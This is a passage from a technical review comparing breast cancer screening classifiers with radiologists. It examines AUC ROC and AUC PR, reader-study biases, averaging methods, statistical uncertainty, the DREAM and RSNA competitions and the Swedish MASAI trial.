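Taib and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,258 readers the classifier beat. The standard deviation they give for the readers' AUC ROC, 0.029, describes variation across the ten test sets, so it cannot show where the classifier ranks among individual readers, as the NYU figures can. Lunit, the classifier's developer, funded the research but, according to Taib and colleagues, had no involvement in producing it. *The top 100 most-cited articles on artificial intelligence in breast radiology* describes an earlier PERFORMS comparison by Chen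 and colleagues (2023), which found no difference between a classifier and 552 readers.

### Consultants and trainees in Singapore

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared the classifier FxMammo with 17 radiologists at one Singapore hospital, who read exams from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists' average AUC ROC rose with experience, from 0.84 for the nine junior residents to 0.85 for the four senior residents and 0.90 for the four consultants. FxMammo had an AUC ROC of 0.93.

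The classifier clearly beat the junior residents. Its lead over the consultants was small and not statistically significant (95% interval −0.01 to 0.05, P = 0.21), although it is described as significant in one sentence of the results. Averaging all 17 readers would have made the classifier look better, because 13 of them were in training.

The Singapore readers also used a much higher threshold than those in the other studies. Without help from the classifier, the consultants had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 96%. Lotter and colleagues' readers averaged 82% sensitivity and 66.9% specificity. Lotter and colleagues had told their readers that the set contained extra cancers, while Goh and colleagues had not, and this may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the Singapore readers recorded on their form whether the exam showed cancer, which is a stricter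 test than whether the woman should come back for more tests.

### Recalculating precision for a screening population

In the PERFORMS test set, 282 of the 393 breasts that the classifier flagged had cancer, a precision of 72%. For the average reader it was 278 of 462, or 60%. The precision formula converts these figures to a lower prevalence. At 0.8%, 10,000 cases would include 80 cancers:

| | Cancers flagged (of 80) | False positives (of 9,920) | Precision |
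|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 71 | 1,248 | 5.4% |
| Average reader | 70 | 2,069 | 3.3% |

The classifier's precision is 1.2 times the reader's in the test set and 1.6 times at low prevalence. When over half of all flags are correct, precision has little room to rise, so even a large drop in false positives raises it only modestly. At low prevalence, nearly all flags are false positives, so cutting false positives by 40% raises precision by almost two thirds.

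The 0.8% figure is illustrative. It is close to the share of exams with cancer in the Danish screening data, but the PERFORMS results are per breast, and the share of breasts with cancer would be about half as high. At 0.4%, the two precisions would be about 2.8% and 1.7%.

These figures are not forecasts of clinical results, because the calculation changes the number of cancer-free cases but not their difficulty. The PERFORMS organisers and a panel of experienced radiologists chose challenging exams, and the average reader flagged 20.8% of the cancer-free breasts. In the Danish data, first readers flagged only 2.3% of the cancer-free exams. According to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, their precision was 18.7%, more than five times the 3.3% in the calculation.

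The calculation could even rank the classifier and the readers in the wrong order. When the Danish researchers set their classifier's threshold to match the first readers' sensitivity, its precision was 17.5%, slightly but statistically significantly below the readers' 18.7%. Most exams in a screening population are cancer-free and easy to read, and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes than radiologists on difficult cancer-free exams may still make more on the easy ones.

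Applying the same formula to readers in other studies shows how much the answer depends on the test:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader, Lotter and colleagues | 82.0% | 66.9% | 68% | 2.0% |
| Average reader, Taib and colleagues | 87.5% | 79.2% | 60% | 3.3% |
| Consultants, Goh and colleagues | 68.5% | 96.0% | 94% | 12% |

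Consultants in Singapore are unlikely to be six times as precise as US breast specialists in everyday work. Most of the gap probably comes from the instructions, thresholds and choice of exams. The recalculation is more useful for comparing a classifier with readers of the same exams, although the Danish result shows that even this comparison may not hold in screening.

### What AUC PR would add

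Reporting AUC PR for these test sets as they stand would add less than readers might expect. Cancers made up 25% to 50% of the cases in the studies by McKinney, Lotter, Taib, Goh and their colleagues, and AUC PR usually agrees with AUC ROC when cancers are that common.

The bell-curve estimates for the 14 NYU readers and the 2019 network show how enrichment could hide a reversal. Keeping both ROC curves fixed and changing only the prevalence gives these values of AUC PR:

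| Prevalence | Average NYU reader | 2019 NYU network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4.3% (the actual NYU reader set) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |

If a quarter of the NYU cases had been cancers, the network would have scored higher than the readers on both AUC ROC and AUC PR, and neither measure would have revealed that the readers were better at the top of the ranking. To check for a similar reversal in the more enriched studies, researchers would need to recalculate the whole precision-recall curve at a low prevalence, or publish the ROC curves in enough detail for others to do so.

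McKinney and colleagues published two results that come closer to this. For their reader study, they calculated a partial area that covers only false positive rates up to 10% and requires the reader or classifier to locate the tumour. The classifier's partial area was 0.0192 larger than the readers'. Dividing by 0.1 gives an average lead of about 19 percentage points in sensitivity over that range. This is good evidence that the classifier's advantage did not come only from cancers far down the ranking. The classifier could still have done worse than the readers at the very top. The NYU curves crossed at a false positive rate of only about 4%, and a classifier could trail below that point and still lead on average up to 10%.

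The other result comes from a sample of 25,856 women in British screening, of whom 414 (1.6%) had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. At a very high threshold, the classifier had a precision of 85.6% and a sensitivity of 41.2%, or about 171 cancers and 29 false positives. Radiologists reading in pairs, with a third opinion when they disagreed, had a precision of 22.8%, but they were deciding whom to call back, not trying to pick out only the most obvious cancers. A fair comparison would need their precision at 41.2% sensitivity. Calculating that would require graded scores from readers, such as the percentages that Wu and colleagues collected, instead of yes-or-no decisions.

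### Smaller leads on ordinary screening exams

Classifiers have generally done better against radiologists in reader studies than on consecutive screening exams, which include every woman who attended during a given period. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises a systematic review of 16 studies. In reader studies with ordinary digital mammograms, the pooled AUC ROC was 0.87 for classifiers and 0.81 for radiologists. For tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays, the values were 0.90 and 0.79. When researchers compared classifiers with the original clinical readings of consecutive exams, the two performed similarly.

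One possible explanation is that clinical records favour the radiologists who created them. A woman without symptoms normally has a biopsy only if a radiologist calls her back. If a classifier flags a tumour that the radiologist dismissed, the record may list the woman as healthy, so the flag counts as a false positive. McKinney and colleagues reduced this bias by using follow-up long enough to include cancers found at the next screening round. Lotter and colleagues call it "gatekeeper bias" and note that reader studies avoid it because researchers establish the outcome of every exam beforehand.

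In the Danish data, the classifier's threshold was set to match the first readers' overall sensitivity. Among cancers detected at screening, the readers flagged 1,252 and the classifier 1,166. Among interval cancers, the readers flagged 39 and the classifier 126. A study that counted only the cancers detected at screening would have put the readers well ahead, although the totals were nearly equal, at 1,291 for the readers and 1,292 for the classifier.

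Radiologists may also perform worse in a reader study than they do at work. All 154 cancer-free exams in the study by Lotter and colleagues had been read as normal in the clinic, and so had each woman's next screening exam. But the five readers flagged about a third of the 154 exams. Context bias may have lowered their thresholds, and Taib and colleagues list the same "laboratory effect" as a limitation of their study. But a lower threshold cannot fully explain a gap in AUC ROC, because AUC ROC depends only on how the exams are ranked.

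Radiologists often have a patient's earlier mammograms at work, and withholding them in a study could affect whether the classifier or the radiologists score higher. Neither Lotter and colleagues nor Taib and colleagues gave their readers these images. McKinney and colleagues provided them where they could, and their classifier still led by 0.115 in AUC ROC, so the absence of earlier images does not account for every large lead.

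A reader study usually compares a classifier with the average individual reader, but many European programmes have two people read each exam. McKinney and colleagues made both comparisons in their British data. The classifier's specificity was 1.2 percentage points higher than the first reader's and its sensitivity 2.7 points higher, although the gain in sensitivity could have been due to chance. It was only non-inferior to the readers' joint decision. In the US data, where one radiologist reads each exam, the classifier's specificity was 5.7 points higher than the radiologists' and its sensitivity 9.4 points higher. Those data came from a single centre and contained extra cancers, so single reading may not be the only reason for the larger lead.

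Results also differ between individual studies of screening exams. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which examined first screening mammograms of Asian women, reports that a classifier had about the same sensitivity as radiologists but higher specificity, precision and AUC ROC. In a German study of more than a million mammograms, described by Schiaffino and colleagues, a classifier had an AUC ROC of 0.95 on data from outside its training sites but was less accurate than unaided radiologists. That AUC is higher than the classifiers' scores in most of these reader studies, but it averages over all thresholds, so the point representing the sensitivity and specificity of the radiologists' actual callback decisions can still lie above the classifier's curve.

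## What coarse scores, averaging and few cancers do to the comparison

A classifier gives nearly every breast its own score. The 14 NYU readers could have scored almost as finely, on a scale from 0% to 100%, but *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* reports that they kept to values matching BI-RADS categories. Each reader's area under the curve is therefore calculated from only a few distinct scores. Classifiers are compared with the average of these 14 areas, which is based on 62 cancers and on readings done under test conditions.

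### Few ratings, few points

BI-RADS categories cover wide ranges of probability of cancer. In the version printed by Imaging Technology News (2018), category 4c runs from 50% to 95% and category 5 covers everything higher. A reader who uses one value per category sorts the most suspicious breasts into only two or three groups, and AUC PR depends mainly on the order of those breasts.

The example with 50 cancers and 1,000 cancer-free breasts shows the effect. Suppose its five thresholds are the only ratings a reader uses:

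| Rating | Cancers with this rating | Cancer-free breasts with this rating | Precision if the reader flags this rating and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| High | 10 | 25 | 50% |
| Middle | 10 | 130 | 20% |
| Low | 5 | 245 | 10% |
| Lowest | 5 | 595 | 4.8% |

These ratings produce only five points on each curve, and the area depends on how the points are joined. Straight lines are correct on the ROC plot because, as Davis and Goadrich explain, one can reach any point on a line by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two thresholds at its ends.

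A straight line gives half credit for each tied pair of a cancer and a cancer-free breast. In the example, 5,850 of the 50,000 pairs are tied, and AUC ROC is 0.88. If the reader had ranked the tied breasts too, AUC ROC could have been anywhere from 0.82 to 0.94. Most readers would probably rank them better than chance, so coarse ratings tend to lower their AUC ROC slightly.

Long lines also make the area depend on parts of the plot with no data. The last line in the example covers 60% of the horizontal axis. *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) reports an extreme case among readers of CT scans of the colon. The readers' confidence scores clustered at two values, so AUC ROC came mostly from parts of the curve with no data and depended on how the curve was fitted. The bell-curve estimates for the NYU readers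 have the same weakness.

### Joining points on the precision-recall curve

On the precision-recall plot, a straight line between two points is usually wrong. Suppose a reader flags TP_A cancers and FP_A cancer-free breasts at one rating, and TP_B and FP_B at the next one down. Flagging a random part of the tied group between them adds, on average, s false positives for each extra cancer:

s = (FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A)

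After x extra cancers, the expected precision is

(TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + s × x)

Davis and Goadrich work through a case that starts with 5 detected cancers and 5 false positives and ends with 10 and 30. Each extra cancer detected adds 5 false positives, so precision goes from 50% to 37.5%, 31.8%, 28.6%, 26.5% and 25%. Precision falls fastest at first, so a straight line between the two endpoints would overstate it at every point in between.

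*Inherent Limits on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023) explains that average precision does not interpolate between two points but uses the precision of the one with higher recall. In a group of tied scores, the precision for each cancer therefore counts all of the group's false positives, which makes average precision lower than the area under a correctly interpolated curve.

The choice of method can matter more than the difference between a reader and a classifier. The table compares four methods on the reader above and on a simulated NYU reader. The simulated reader follows the bell-curve estimate for the average NYU reader, which has an AUC PR of 0.36 on a continuous scale. But it uses only five ratings, with thresholds at false positive rates of 0.5%, 3%, 15% and 40%.

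| Method | AUC PR, example reader | AUC PR, simulated NYU reader |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Correct interpolation | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Straight lines, level up to the first point | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Straight lines, starting at 100% precision | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The 2019 network's AUC PR of 0.318 falls in the middle of the last column. The network's area would barely change with the method of joining the points, because its scores have few ties. Wu and colleagues describe their metrics without saying which method they used. If they used straight lines, part of the readers' lead on AUC PR may be an artefact, but if they used average precision, the lead may be understated.

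The distortion is greatest when a reader gives only yes-or-no decisions, which leave a single point between the ends of the curve. US screening radiologists had a sensitivity of 87.6% and a precision of 5.2%. Drawing a straight line from 100% precision to that point would give them an AUC PR of about 0.46, but correct interpolation gives about 0.05.

Common software makes this mistake. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (2024), Chen, Miao and colleagues tested ten tools. They estimate that more than 3,000 published studies have used them. On one set of yes-or-no predictions about cell types, the tools produced six different values of AUC PR, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first, tenth or last depending on the tool and settings. Most of the tools agreed on AUC ROC. Chen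 and colleagues advise researchers to name the tool, its version and its method, and to report results from more than one method where possible.

Another option is to change the axes. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing models, includes a curve that plots rescaled precision against rescaled recall. These rescaled values are called "gains", and points on the curve can validly be joined with straight lines.

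### Averaging 14 readers

There are several ways to combine 14 readers' results into one benchmark. Wu and colleagues report the mean of the readers' individual areas. Shen and colleagues plotted average curves, using the readers' mean sensitivity at each false positive rate and their mean precision at each level of recall. The area under each average curve equals the mean of the individual areas, so these two methods agree.

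Averaging readers' precision-recall curves gives a different result from averaging their ROC curves and then converting the average to precision and recall. Suppose two readers each flag 30 of 50 cancers, one with 10 false positives and the other with 90. Their precisions are 75% and 25%, which average 50%. A classifier that flagged 30 cancers with 50 false positives, the readers' average, would have a precision of 37.5%.

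Likewise, a classifier that matched the readers' average false positive rate at every sensitivity would have the same AUC ROC as the average reader but a lower AUC PR. Its precision would fall short of the readers' mean precision by roughly the variance of their precisions divided by that mean. If the NYU readers' precisions varied about as much as their AUC PR values did, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the shortfall would be around 0.01. It would be larger if their curves often crossed. The shortfall is probably a small part of the 0.046 by which the average reader beat the 2019 network.

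Averaging the readers' yes-or-no decisions biases the comparison against them. If several people rank breasts equally well but use different thresholds, their points lie on one ROC curve, and the average of those points falls below it. Shen and colleagues give a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points for the readers' specificity. On the bell-curve estimate, that much variation would lower the average reader's sensitivity by about one point, so it explains little of GMIC's lead at that operating point.

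A majority vote instead measures the accuracy of a committee. It gives only one operating point, so it has no area under the curve to compare with a classifier's unless someone also counts how many readers voted yes for each breast.

The mean reader's curve may also not match the shape of any individual radiologist's curve. If only one of the 14 radiologists reads a woman's exam, that radiologist may perform much better or worse than the mean. The share of readers that a classifier beats is often easier to interpret than its distance from their mean.

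The best reader is also a poor benchmark, because scores on a limited set of exams include some luck, and the reader who comes first was probably luckier than most. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 14 will on average be 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The best NYU scores were 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on AUC ROC and 1.8 on AUC PR, so both could occur without an exceptional reader. If luck accounted for half the variance between readers, we would expect someone who scored 0.453 on AUC PR to score about 0.41 on new exams.

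The best score among 14 readers is therefore a slightly inflated standard, and a classifier that falls short of it may still be as good as the reader who set it. The best of five readers is on average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so beating all five, as Lotter and colleagues' classifier did, is easier than beating all 14.

### Sixty-two cancers

The number of cancers limits the comparison more than the number of readers does, especially on AUC PR. On the NYU reader set, Stadnick and colleagues give an AUC PR interval of 0.271 to 0.538 for the GMIC ensemble. This interval covers nearly 90% of the readers' range, so the ensemble could be close to the weakest reader or better than all of them.

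The AUC ROC interval is much narrower, from 0.836 to 0.920. It is about 1.9 times as wide as the standard deviation of the readers' scores, compared with 5.4 times for AUC PR. AUC PR is less certain because it depends heavily on the few breasts at the top of the ranking.

Adding more cancers would narrow the AUC PR interval, but slowly. On the Swedish data set, with 524 exams that showed cancer, the ensemble's interval runs from 0.447 to 0.543. That is 36% as wide as on the NYU reader set, close to the 34% expected if the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cancers. By that rule, halving the NYU interval would take a reader set with about 250 cancers.

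*Resolving power* (2023), which compares how well different measures distinguish models, raises the question of whether the advantages of the precision-recall curve are worth this loss of certainty. With small numbers, the area under the curve also depends more on how it is computed. In object detection, researchers often smooth the curve by giving each level of recall the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) warns that this smoothing changes the area more when there are few examples and the points are far apart.

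### Readers as a sample

Stadnick and colleagues' bootstrap resamples only the exams. Applied to the readers' average, it would show how the same 14 people might do on other exams, but not how 14 other radiologists would do. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis treats both the readers and the exams as samples. In a simple version, the variance of the readers' average area has three parts:

variance = R / J + C + I / J

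J is the number of readers. R is the variance in their underlying skill, and C is the variance from drawing exams that are easier or harder for everyone. I is the variance from exams that suit some readers better than others. More readers reduce the first and last terms, but only more exams can reduce C. A bootstrap over exams alone leaves out R / J, so it can make a result look more certain than it is, especially in a study with five or six readers.

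In the NYU study, the spread between readers who saw the same exams reflects R and I together. Dividing the standard deviation of the 14 readers' AUC PR, 0.0496, by the square root of 14 gives a standard error of 0.013. The GMIC ensemble's interval implies a standard error of about 0.07 from the exams. More readers would therefore have made the estimate of AUC PR only a little more certain.

These figures allow a rough check on the reversal that Wu and colleagues found, if we assume that the 2019 network's scores were about as uncertain as the GMIC ensemble's. The network scored 0.046 lower than the average reader on AUC PR. Both were tested on the same exams, so the difference between them should be more stable than either score. But even if that halved the standard error to about 0.035, a gap of 0.046 could easily be chance. On AUC ROC, the network scored 0.098 higher, which is about three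 standard errors even without any benefit from shared exams. There is therefore good evidence that the network was better than the average reader on AUC ROC, but only weak evidence that it was worse on AUC PR. GLAM gives somewhat firmer evidence of a reversal, because it scored 0.135 lower than the readers on AUC PR.

MRMC methods were developed mainly for the ROC area, and there does not seem to be an established version for AUC PR. *Compare two Precision-Recall curves*, the code for an R function, uses a bootstrap to test the difference between two areas. It takes one set of true answers and two sets of predictions, so it could compare a classifier with one reader but not with a sample of readers.

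One could extend the bootstrap by randomly drawing 14 readers and then exams, both with replacement, keeping each woman's two breasts together. Sampling women with and without cancer separately would keep the prevalence nearly constant. The researchers would subtract the readers' average AUC PR from the classifier's in each new sample, and the spread of those differences would reflect the uncertainty from sampling both readers and exams. This requires every reader's rating for every breast, so the published averages are not enough.

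### How readers behave in a test

All these calculations assume that readers rank mammograms in a study as they would at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this by adding 50 exams with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months. Only about 1% of exams showed cancer, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that an exam did not belong. Later, six of them read all 100 exams in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

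The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the change probably came from readers using a lower threshold for flagging an exam. People become less willing to report a target they rarely see, and Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence changed readers' confidence ratings but not their AUC ROC. If only the threshold moves, AUC ROC and AUC PR stay the same, but the readers' sensitivity changes. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags the same exams in either setting, so a test with many cancers can make readers look more sensitive, relative to the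 classifier, than they would be at work.

Evans and colleagues could not separate the effect of prevalence from the other differences between a clinic and a laboratory. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, also found that people missed more targets when targets were rare. Their study took place entirely in a laboratory, which suggests that prevalence itself matters. Where the reading takes place may matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 test-set readings by 335 Australian radiologists and found no overall difference between those done at workshops and those done in clinics, although both groups knew they were taking a test.

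Other evidence suggests that laboratory conditions make readers worse. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms that already had clinical decisions. They performed significantly better in the clinic, and their results varied less between readers there. This doesn't directly contradict Evans and colleagues, since finding more cancers is only one part of performance. But because results varied less in the clinic, the range of scores in a reader study may exaggerate how much radiologists differ at work, and a classifier's place in that range may not be the same in the clinic.

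Readers are also at a disadvantage when they lack information. Shen and colleagues suggest that the NYU readers' sensitivity was low, at 62.1%, because they lacked earlier mammograms and clinical details. However, work by Akwo, Trieu and colleagues gives reason to expect earlier mammograms to improve specificity more than sensitivity. For *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* (2025), they had eight radiologists read exams from 72 women with and without earlier images. Sensitivity did not improve for most types of lesion. It rose from 61% to 75% for masses with spiky edges, but there were only five of these. The group had previously found, from the same readings, that earlier images improved specificity.

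Fewer false positives would raise a reader's precision, so withholding earlier images may have lowered both the AUC ROC and the AUC PR of the NYU readers. With the extra specificity, a reader could also lower the threshold and catch more cancers, which would fit Shen and colleagues' explanation.

Some comparisons withhold earlier mammograms from radiologists, but classifiers often lack them too, sometimes when the radiologists have them. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used several older sets of readings, and in some of them the radiologists had seen earlier mammograms that the classifier did not process. Giving both sides a single exam is a fair test of who gets more out of those images, but a less fair test of who would do better in a clinic, where a radiologist can use earlier mammograms and a classifier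 built for single exams cannot.

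## What competitions and screening programmes measure

A screening clinic has to decide which women to call back, so the people who run it need to know how a classifier performs at one threshold, which neither AUC ROC nor AUC PR shows. Competitions and screening programmes use several other measures, which can rank classifiers and radiologists differently from either AUC.

### The DREAM challenge

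The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a competition for breast cancer classifiers, ran from 2016 to 2017 and attracted 126 teams. Its classifiers are now old, but the organisers tested them on ordinary screening exams instead of a set enriched with cancer cases. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. The main test used 43,257 exams from 25,657 women in Washington State, 283 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. Teams never saw these images; they submitted software, which the organisers ran behind a firewall.

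The organisers ranked entries mainly by AUC ROC. The radiologists had recorded only whether to call each woman back, so Schaffter and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9% and compared specificity. The last two columns below convert specificity to counts and precision, assuming one exam with cancer for each woman diagnosed.

| | AUC ROC | Specificity at 85.9% sensitivity | False positives | Precision |
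|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 0.858 | 66.3% | 14,500 | 1.7% |
| Ensemble of the eight best | 0.895 | 76.1% | 10,300 | 2.3% |
| Radiologists | | 90.5% | 4,100 | 5.6% |
| Ensemble and radiologist combined | 0.942 | 92.0% | 3,400 | 6.6% |

At the same sensitivity, the best single classifier had about three and a half times as many false positives as the radiologists. Gatekeeper bias, which favours the radiologists who created the clinical records, is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

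Comparing areas under the ROC curve would have favoured the ensemble, even though it had two and a half times as many false positives as the radiologists at their sensitivity. The ensemble's area was 0.895. Joining the radiologists' single point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives 0.882, the average of their sensitivity and specificity. Their yes-or-no decisions leave about a fifth of the pairs of cancer and cancer-free exams tied, and each tie gets half credit. The ensemble also ranked the exams in those pairs, including many that no clinic would consider calling back.

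AUC ROC and specificity also ranked two of the classifiers differently, though the differences were smaller. The best entry that used only the latest images had an AUC ROC of 0.855 and a specificity of 68.5% at the radiologists' sensitivity. The best entry that could also use earlier mammograms and clinical information had a slightly higher AUC ROC, 0.858, but a lower specificity, 66.3%, at the same sensitivity.

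Schaffter and colleagues combined the ensemble with a radiologist by fitting a model to the eight classifiers' scores and the radiologist's decision. The combined model reduced false positives by about 16% in the US data. In a second test on 166,578 Swedish exams, it raised specificity from the first reader's 96.7% to 98.5%, which cut false positives by more than half. It did not improve on the joint decision of two Swedish readers, whose specificity was already 98.5% at a higher sensitivity. Schaffter and colleagues had fitted the model to single readers' decisions, so it may have given the joint decision too little weight. As with the NYU hybrids, no radiologist saw a classifier's score.

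### The RSNA challenge

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a larger competition from November 2022 to February 2023, with 1,687 teams by its own count. In *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer*, Chen, Partridge and colleagues (2025) tested 1,537 of the algorithms on exams from 5,415 women in the United States and Australia. They counted each breast as a separate case, for a total of 10,830.

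The typical algorithm flagged very few breasts. Median sensitivity was 27.6%, median specificity 98.7% and median precision 36.9%. The top-ranked algorithm had a sensitivity of 48.6%, a specificity of 99.5% and a precision of 64.6%. These figures imply that about 2% of the breasts had cancer.

The way RSNA scored the competition probably explains much of this caution. *Mammography Baseline*, a tutorial from Rwanda's health ministry that uses the competition's data, gives the measure as the probabilistic F1 score. The ordinary F1 score combines precision and sensitivity at one threshold:

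F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

This is the same as 2 × TP / (flags + P), where TP is the number of cancers flagged, "flags" is the number of breasts flagged and P is the number of cancers in the set. In the earlier example with 50 cancers and 1,000 cancer-free breasts, it gives:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
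| 60 | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0 | 100% | 4.8% | 0.09 |

The threshold that gives the highest F1 misses 20 of the 50 cancers. Lowering it to 40 would find 10 more, but would add 130 false positives and reduce F1 by about two fifths.

Yacouby and Axman (2020), in *Probabilistic Extension of Precision, Recall, and F1 Score*, proposed a version for language software that uses a classifier's scores directly, without a threshold. A breast with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a flag. If pTP is the sum of the scores of breasts with cancer, and pFP is the sum of the scores of breasts without it, then

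probabilistic F1 = 2 × pTP / (pTP + pFP + P)

Unlike AUC ROC and AUC PR, the probabilistic F1 depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a breast has a chance q of containing cancer. Raising its score by a small amount adds that amount to the denominator and, on average, 2q times that amount to the numerator. The probabilistic F1 therefore rises if q is more than half the current F1, and falls if q is less.

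A competitor who wants to win would therefore do best to set the scores of breasts above that cut-off to 1 and all others to 0. In the example, a classifier that gave each breast its true probability of cancer would have a probabilistic F1 of 0.39. Replacing those probabilities with 1 at or above the threshold of 60, and 0 below it, would raise this to 0.55 but discard most of the ranking.

The cut-off is high by clinical standards. The top algorithm's precision and sensitivity give an F1 of about 0.55, so flagging another breast would raise its F1 only if the chance of cancer in that breast was above about 28%. US radiologists, whose precision is 5.2%, call back many women whose chance of cancer is far lower. At a prevalence of 2%, their sensitivity of 87.6% and specificity of 90.2% would give an F1 of 0.26. An algorithm with the competition's median sensitivity and specificity would score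 0.29, even though it would miss almost three quarters of the cancers.

Yan Chen, who led the analysis, said the algorithms' thresholds were "optimized for positive predictive value and high specificity" (RSNA, 2025). That fits the incentive, but many algorithms were probably also poor at ranking. The median precision was only 36.9% even at these cautious thresholds, so a lower threshold would have produced many more false positives.

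F1 treats precision and sensitivity symmetrically, but Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) argue in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* that it is rarely the best compromise between ranking by precision and ranking by sensitivity.

### Combining the top entries

Chen and colleagues also combined the best algorithms by flagging a breast if any of them flagged it. The table adds precision and F1 for these ensembles, assuming that 2% of breasts had cancer. The last column is the area under straight lines through each ensemble's single ROC point.

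| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Area through one ROC point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top algorithm | 48.6% | 99.5% | 65% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Top 3 combined | 60.7% | 98.8% | 51% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Top 10 combined | 67.8% | 97.8% | 39% | 0.49 | 0.83 |

The ensemble of ten has the lowest F1 of the three but the highest ROC area. This suggests AUC ROC could have ranked the competition's entries quite differently. However, the areas in the table come from yes-or-no decisions, so the top algorithm's full AUC ROC may be far above 0.74, and ranking all 1,537 algorithms properly would require their original scores.

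The ensemble of three found about 26 more cancers than the top algorithm, with roughly 70 more false positives. Chen and colleagues conclude that the algorithms identified different cancers. Some of the gain may come from flagging more breasts, which any single algorithm would also do at a lower threshold. Comparing the ensemble with the top algorithm at the same specificity would separate the two effects. Combining algorithms cannot correct an error that they all make. RSNA shows an invasive cancer that none of the top ten flagged and a benign case that all ten flagged.

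RSNA reports that the ensemble of ten performed close to an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia. Its figures are similar to those of first readers in the Danish screening data, whose sensitivity was about 64% and specificity 97.7%. But the Danish sensitivity includes interval cancers, while all the cancers in the RSNA set were detected at screening. Among screen-detected cancers, the Danish first readers flagged 85%, well above the ensemble's 67.8%. Gatekeeper bias inflates the 85%, so neither comparison is quite fair.

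### One operating point in live screening

Screening programmes usually report the cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened. They also report the callback rate and the precision among women called back. With π for prevalence, S for sensitivity and F for the false positive rate, these are:

cancer detection rate = πS

callback rate = πS + (1 − π)F

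precision = cancer detection rate / callback rate

Detection rate, callback rate and precision all describe the decisions a programme made, so they describe a single operating point. A higher detection rate does not by itself show that a programme has become more accurate, because a lower threshold would also find more cancers. The callback rate or precision shows how many more false positives came with the extra cancers.

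The strongest evidence from live screening comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two reading procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the other group, the commercial classifier Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each exam that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the scores and, for higher-risk exams, marks on suspicious areas.

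*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the numbers of callbacks, detected cancers and readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds sensitivity and specificity after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

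| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Precision among women called back | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

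With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives, and did 44% fewer readings. Sensitivity and precision both rose while specificity stayed the same, so a lower threshold alone does not explain the improvement.

The evidence on interval cancers is less conclusive. The group screened with AI support had 12% fewer, but this could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The interval does rule out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

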